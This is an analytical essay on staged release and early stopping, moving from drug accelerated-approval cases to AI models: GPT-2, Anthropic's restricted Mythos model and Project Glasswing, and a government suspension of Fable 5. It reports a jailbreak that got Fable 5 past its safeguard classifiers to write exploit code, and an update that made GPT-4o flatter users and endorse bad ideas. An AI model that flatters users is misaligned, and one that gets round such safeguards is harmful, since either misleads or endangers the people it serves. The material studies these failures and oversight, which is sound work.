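Stopping a trial early also ends the comparison before late harms can appear. When a technology will be hard to withdraw, organisers should therefore let a board stop the trial early for harm but seldom for benefit. A good interim result can justify a larger trial while the first users remain under observation.

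Stopping a trial early because of poor results can also cause trouble. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later data from one trial looked favourable, while the other remained negative. The FDA's advisers voted against approval, but in 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug removed plaques from the brain. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that Biogen got nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

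### Will those in charge act?

The case for a trial depends on those in charge acting on what it reveals. The record of accelerated approval only partly supports the expectation that they will. Regulators and companies did withdraw 31 cancer uses, most of them without a formal dispute. But they often took years, and medicine is a favourable case, since the FDA has clear authority and doctors can usually stop prescribing a drug. Even the seven months for Pepaxto exceeded the 24 weeks allowed for deciding and withdrawing in the worked example of the timing condition.

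One obstacle is that people promise a strict review because it helps them get permission, but have little reason to want it when the date arrives. The problem is worse when delay is profitable. The inspector general estimated that public insurers spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, or about $250 million per drug per year. A company that expects its trial to fail can earn a great deal by finishing it a year late. Regulators could remove this incentive by having insurers hold back part of the price until the results arrive.

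Regulators can also break their own commitments. A criterion does not bind officials if they can overrule it when a decision becomes unpopular. Before the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2016, key staff thought the drug should restore at least 10% of the normal level of a muscle protein. The level in the trials was below 1%, but the FDA approved it anyway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory results and still sells the drug.

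Sunk costs also make it harder to stop. People dislike admitting mistakes, and even a bad purchase may be worth keeping once the money is spent. If the health service in the example has already bought the scanner, it should keep using it as long as the benefits exceed the running costs, even if it would never buy another. Leases and refund clauses help, as does giving the review to people who did not make the original decision.

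People who depend on a technology are probably the hardest obstacle to stopping it. In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. In August 2010 it proposed to withdraw the drug because the companies had never confirmed the benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the FDA let it stay on the market. Beakes-Read and colleagues still list the obligation to confirm the benefit as open at the end of 2021, 25 years after approval. The patients may have been right that midodrine helped them, but by then removing it would have hurt people whether or not the evidence was good.

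Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys combines several of these problems. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA granted full approval for children who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded a halt to shipments. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the FDA again allowed treatment of patients who can walk. Doctors give the therapy once and cannot remove it, so no later decision could withdraw it from the nearly 1,000 people already treated.

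### When a strict rule is wrong

A rigid rule can also force people to withdraw something useful. In 2005 the FDA restricted the lung cancer drug gefitinib after a large trial found no significant survival benefit. By then, researchers had discovered that it works mainly in tumours with a particular mutation, and in 2015 the agency approved it for those patients. Deadlines can mislead too. In four of the 12 cases with revised dates, the trial ran slowly because patients' cancers took longer than expected to progress, which may have been good news for them.

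Many of the companies, insurers and patient groups that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed accept some flexibility when results are ambiguous. That flexibility can keep a drug with safety problems on the market for longer, as happened with Ocaliva, a liver drug that the FDA approved in 2016. Its confirmatory trial failed, but a comparison with untreated patients looked favourable, so the FDA left it on the market while considering more data. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw the drug.

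Organisers can set a strict default for missing evidence without deciding every outcome in advance. If the evidence is missing at a review date, they can stop accepting new users and let existing ones continue for a stated period. People who did not grant the original permission could then allow one extension and publish their reasons. This works for a prescription drug, but not for an organism that spreads by itself.

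Reviewers should also have less room to make exceptions as the closing date approaches. Regulators could bring gefitinib back, although some patients may have gone without it in the meantime. But once withdrawal is infeasible, nobody can correct the mistake of keeping a technology that should have been withdrawn. An extension should therefore never run past the last useful decision date. If that date is month 30 and the review is in month 24, the reviewers can allow six more months at most, however promising the next results sound.

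## Staged release of AI models

*Staged release* means giving access to an AI model, or to larger versions of it, in steps instead of all at once. A developer might start with a few dozen testers, move on to paying customers and finally open the model to everyone. The steps work as a trial only if the developer can reverse them after a bad result, which depends mainly on whether users receive the model itself or only its answers.

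### Servers and copies

Most commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer owns or rents, and users send them requests over the internet. The developer can see how people use the model, change it overnight, or cut everyone off within hours. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and cannot withdraw them afterward. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

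Sharing a model's weights only with selected people gives little protection. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who had applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

A developer who gives more people access to a hosted model can reverse each expansion, at least at first. Developers can't recall published weights, so releasing those in stages only lets them decide later whether to publish the next, larger model.

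The reversal window for a hosted model can also close, though more slowly. Once a rival offers the same capability, switching off the first model no longer makes that capability unavailable. Withdrawal also gets harder as businesses build the model into their work and some users become attached to it. Competitors can train their own models on its answers (distillation), and the developer can't take back answers it has already sent.

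### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with a language model called GPT-2. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version, less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It published two medium-sized versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

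Researchers studied the effects in the months between releases. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10 on average, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's texts. The company reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was mildly reassuring, but people who misuse a model rarely report it, and the full version had not yet been public.

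In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own reconstruction of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore been able to keep the capability from the public for about six months. By November it could no longer do so, whatever its studies had found.

### The purpose of Project Glasswing

In 2026 another American company, Anthropic, restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. This general-purpose model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

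On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not offer the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

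The interval was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had an equally good tool, and to give Anthropic time to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try the safeguards first on a weaker model. Only the safeguards were a condition for wider access. Anthropic did not say how many flaws had to be fixed before then or what test the safeguards had to pass, and it would decide for itself when they were good enough.

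That condition is loose by the standards of a binding review. The partners' work could also provide little evidence about it, because engineers who scan their own code can find out how well a model detects flaws but learn almost nothing about how well a filter resists people trying to get around it.

### Flaws found faster than people could fix them

Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

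Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The table covers flaws of every severity. Its May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and its November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
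|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already waiting, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and because some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check are false alarms.

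Outsiders have questioned the figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's public ledger also listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, still considers such tools very valuable.

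In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expects people to trust it about the details. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered it. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw is serious, but an independent auditor could check that without making the flaw public.

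Repairs went much faster where people could fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's security product with a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open source therefore mainly lacked people with the time and authority to make repairs.

The head start was also short by the software industry's own standards. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, which brings the total to about 59 days. The public release came 63 days after the announcement, so maintainers would have had to learn of a typical flaw by 11 April, four days after the announcement, for users to have the usual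 time to update. Releasing the model without safeguards that soon would have been very hard to defend.

### From "yet to develop" to public release

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests related to cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

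Anthropic's assessment had changed quickly. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described them as something the company had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic announced that they were ready. It had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the work was presumably well advanced by 2 June.

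It had also settled for an easier goal than making safeguards both strong and precise, which it had described on 2 June as the difficulty. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. At launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some harmless requests about security. This was a reasonable way to release the model sooner, because a scientist who gets an answer from a weaker model is harmed far less than the victims of an attack that the safeguards failed to stop.

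The timing of the release raised questions about motives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong interest in concluding that its best product is safe to sell, though neither fact shows that money determined the date.

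Critics had also been suspicious of the original restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and said it had "elements of a publicity stunt", although the caution might be justified. The software developer Simon Willison was more favourable in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). After the June launch, *Behold Mythos!* called it reasonable to have a restricted version and a public one while security teams continued their work. The flaws that maintainers confirmed and patched are evidence that the original restriction was necessary, even if it was also good publicity.

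Unequal access is a more lasting problem. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to roughly 200. It estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most 0.2% of them had this one. A bank in the programme could repair its systems months before a competitor outside it. Anthropic's best defence is that it chose organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people.

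Security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access since October. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still restricts its newest model of this kind to vetted organisations, while the public gets the version with safeguards. A temporary restriction has become a lasting division between two groups of users, and a private company decides who belongs to each group.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

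On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

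The episode shows that a developer can easily switch off a hosted model, but that doing so may achieve little. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company known for open-weight models, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these tests are right, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was switched off. Switching the model off would have mattered much more if the jailbreak had unlocked the abilities that only a Mythos-class model had.

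Some users already relied on the model. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its writer's software project, which stopped because the older models were much less accurate at it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to prepare to reroute their systems and to record which substitute they used. But after only three days of access, most customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before.

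Withdrawing a model would be harder after a year. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing Fable 5 converted a huge body of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. A company that plans around such speed may not keep the team. Developers could check for this dependence by having large customers go back to an older model for a day every few months.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. The point about process is good, but the one about the number of users is weaker, because it would apply equally to a dangerous model and would become more persuasive the longer that model stayed in use.

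Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks at once. The scale would be more useful if it also stated which score requires the developer to switch the model off.

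### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew versions of the same model twice, with very different results. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed even bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the update, and few people objected.

By OpenAI's own account, the update did well in the company's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same result.

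On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model as scheduled.

Each withdrawal took much the same technical work. The flattering version of GPT-4o had been in use for three days, and people preferred the version before it. By August 2025, people had used GPT-4o for about 15 months, and those attached to it didn't regard a more capable model as a replacement. A low share of use can hide such attachment, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

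The gradual removal worked better than the sudden one. Most users moved to newer models over six months, and the rest had two weeks' notice. Developers could plan for a gradual removal by stating at launch how long a model will stay available. But withdrawing a model slowly is a poor choice if it is harming the people most attached to it. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to suicides.

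### Adaptation buffers

Even if nobody depends on a hosted model, its developer can keep a capability from the public only until others reproduce it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. Society needs this time to prepare for misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

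Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, a government that wanted to stop everyone from building one would have to watch more and more people and computers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on adaptation, but as a complement to limits on what models can do.

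Blocking distillation and guarding weights against theft can support a staged release. These measures can't keep a capability secret for good, but they can lengthen the time before rivals have it too. A public announcement may shorten that time, because rivals learn that the capability is possible and roughly how to look for it.

Estimates of the buffer's length vary widely. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a broad index of test scores, it put the average gap at about three months. Test scores may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can train their models for well-known tests. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

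If the closing date is the end of the buffer, it could fall anywhere between early July 2026, three months after the April announcement, and June 2027, Anthropic's longer estimate. The buffer began before the announcement, because Anthropic and some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

By November the capability was spreading to less restricted models. On an Anthropic test of whether a model can rediscover known flaws, the company's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards removed, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. On another security test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies used different tasks, so the second comparison only weakly suggests that OpenAI had caught up. These models were still hosted, and their developers could limit who used them without safeguards.

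A six-month buffer would be too short at the recent pace of repairs. Anthropic estimated in May that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. At three patches a day, maintainers would fix about 15% of that number in six months and 30% in a year. Paying more maintainers would help as much as lengthening the buffer. Governments and companies can decide to do that, whereas a longer buffer depends on delaying rivals, which no one can be sure of doing.

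The buffer also limits what a trial can show. With a six-month buffer, a developer could observe a limited release for three months and use the other three for repairs. Three months is enough to learn which requests people make and which safeguards fail, but not whether programmers lose skills they no longer practise. Some defences also take much longer to build than software patches. Better ventilation could help protect people from a dangerous virus designed with a model's help, but six months would not be enough to improve it in most public buildings.

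### How long outsiders get to test a model

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer to ignore, but only if they get enough time before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said it took two months of testing to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

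The evidence from Fable 5 is mixed. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In a programme that rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, participants tested the model for over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the British institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". Anthropic did not say how long this window was, and it launched the model before the institute had finished looking.

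A thousand hours of testing is little compared with public use. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, finding no universal jailbreaks in that time would put their rate below about one in 333 hours, by the rule of three. If 100 million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them spends an hour attacking it on the first day, that adds up to another thousand hours, and up to three successes would be consistent with the test results. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled tester who keeps working for a month may find what a thousand beginners would miss. This is a reason to give a few experts more time instead of simply adding testers.

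Monitoring after release can find some of the problems missed before release. Anthropic keeps all business customers' traffic with certain models for 30 days to investigate attacks, then deletes almost all of it. If an attacker finds a flaw with a model's help and waits two months to use it, the record of how they found it may be gone.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials could test these models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The commitment is useful, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum number of days.

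The suspension gives some idea of how many days would be enough. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to review the Amazon jailbreak, build a new classifier and test it. If testers reported a similar problem a week before launch, the developer would have to postpone the release to fix it first. Three weeks of testing, 18 days of repairs and a week of retesting would take 46 days. If Fable 5's safeguards were not finished until 2 June, this schedule would have moved its launch from 9 June to 18 July. By then, the customary 90 days for the first flaws reported under Project Glasswing would also have passed.
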